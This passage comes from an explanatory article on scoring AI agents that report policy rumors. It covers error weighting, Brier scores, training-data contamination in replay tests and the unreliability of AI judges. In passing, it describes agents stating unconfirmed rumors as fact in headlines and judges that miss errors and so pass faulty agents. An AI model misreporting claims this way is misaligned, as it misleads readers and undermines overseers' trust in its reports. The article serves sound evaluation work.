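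The best agent depends on how serious each error is. If stating a rumor as fact is *w* times as bad as failing to state a confirmed claim, the weighted error totals are 5 + 40*w* for Agent A, 40 + 2*w* for Agent B and 100 for Agent C. At *w* = 5, the totals are 205, 50 and 100, so Agent A does worse than Agent C, which never states a fact. Agent A is best only if *w* is below about 0.9, and Agent C only if *w* is above 30.

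The share of an agent's stated facts that are confirmed also depends on the mix of claims it receives. An agent that monitors rumors may receive nine of them for every confirmed claim. With that mix and the same error rates, only 21% of Agent A's stated facts would be confirmed, compared with 77% of Agent B's. Developers should therefore publish both error rates rather than one combined score.

The table doesn't show what the agents did with the rumors they didn't state as fact. Agent C might have reported all 100 with their origins and clear warnings, or it might have ignored them. For a user who wants early warning, the scorecard needs another row for rumors that the agent correctly reported as unconfirmed. The test also needs more than 100 cases to measure rare errors well, since 2 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 7%.

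### The Brier score

An agent that gives probabilities needs a separate score based on outcomes. The Brier score suits this purpose. It is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. The earlier forecast of a 31% chance that a regulator would delay its rule would score 0.69², or 0.48, if the regulator delayed it and 0.31², or 0.10, if it didn't. An agent gets the best expected score by giving the probability it believes, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging toward 50%.

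Suppose an agent sorts 100 rumors into 25 promising ones and 75 weak ones. By their deadlines, 20 rumors come true, 15 from the promising group and 5 from the weak group.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every rumor | 0.250 |
| 0% for every rumor | 0.200 |
| 20% for every rumor | 0.160 |
| 100% for the promising rumors, 0% for the weak ones | 0.150 |
| 60% for the promising rumors, 7% for the weak ones | 0.107 |

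The last two rows use the same sorting, so the whole difference in their scores comes from overconfidence. Forecasting 0% every time requires no knowledge of the rumors, but it beats forecasting 50% here because most of them were false. An agent's score should always appear next to the score from forecasting the base rate every time. Scores from different sets of rumors aren't comparable, since a set in which almost nothing comes true is easier to forecast.

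The Brier score can't replace the score for wording, because an agent could forecast well and still write "the regulator has delayed the rule" in its headline when the delay is unconfirmed.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

A replay test doesn't work if the agent's training data includes the outcome. The data for a model trained in the summer of 2026 may well include reports that Trump signed the order on state AI laws, and telling the model that the date is November 20, 2025 doesn't remove that information. Its forecasts would look excellent, and it might also state a rumor as fact because it was trained on later reports confirming it.

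The safest way to keep the model from already knowing the outcome is to use claims from after its training data ends, although the developer then needs new claims for each new model. Another way is to ask the model about each claim without any documents and drop the claims it answers confidently. This will also remove some claims that are easy to guess. The chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested correctly answered 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions without searching, even though the events happened after their training. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Replacing real names with invented ones, as Hu and colleagues did in some of their tests, also hides the outcome, but the developer then has to rewrite the official records too.

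The archive can also reveal the outcome. A news site may update a November story in December and keep the original date, or show a later headline in a list of related articles. The developer should use copies saved before the cutoff instead of live pages with early dates, and search those copies for later dates and events.

Testing on new rumors as they appear avoids both problems. Suzgun and colleagues did this by running each day's questions while the news was fresh. A developer can score wording within a day or so, but can't score forecasts until their deadlines, which may be months away. A developer could use the replay test to compare designs quickly, then check the best one with a smaller live test.

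### When to trust an AI judge

When a test involves hundreds of long reports, a few people can't read them all, so developers often use another model as the judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) suggests that these judges can be very unreliable. The researchers took 472 examples of research agents' work and inserted one error into a copy of each. They asked 14 models to score the original and the damaged version separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

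The best success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in tool use, and 47.5% for errors in finished reports. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest judges in the test, scored 19.3%, 53.0% and 35.0%. Ties counted as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. A judge that gave both versions four out of five had missed the error but had not preferred the damaged version. Ties are still a problem for developers, because a judge that misses errors will pass a faulty agent.

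Zhu and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports. The judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had also written the false documents and powered some of the agents, but the reviewers didn't see its verdicts. It probably did so well because it was given the exact false conclusion and only had to decide whether the report endorsed it, while the judges in *Time to REFLECT* had to notice an unspecified error somewhere in the work.

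Judging the strength of a claim falls between these extremes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had a model rate how confident 100 answers sounded on a five-point scale, and its ratings correlated with human reviewers' ratings at 0.72. The correlation was 0.62 for judgments of whether a source supported a statement. Judges like these are useful for comparing averages but unreliable on any single sentence.

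A judge for policy rumors should assess one claim at a time and decide only whether the report states it as fact, reports it as unconfirmed, denies it or leaves it out. The judge shouldn't have to decide what the evidence supported, because the people who read the archive have already done so. It should answer separately for the headline and the body.

When an agent rarely makes errors, even a good judge's false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Suppose the judge catches both of the rumors that Agent B stated as fact, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98. It would report about seven errors instead of two, more than tripling Agent B's apparent error rate. People should reread every passage the judge flags, along with a random sample of those it passed.
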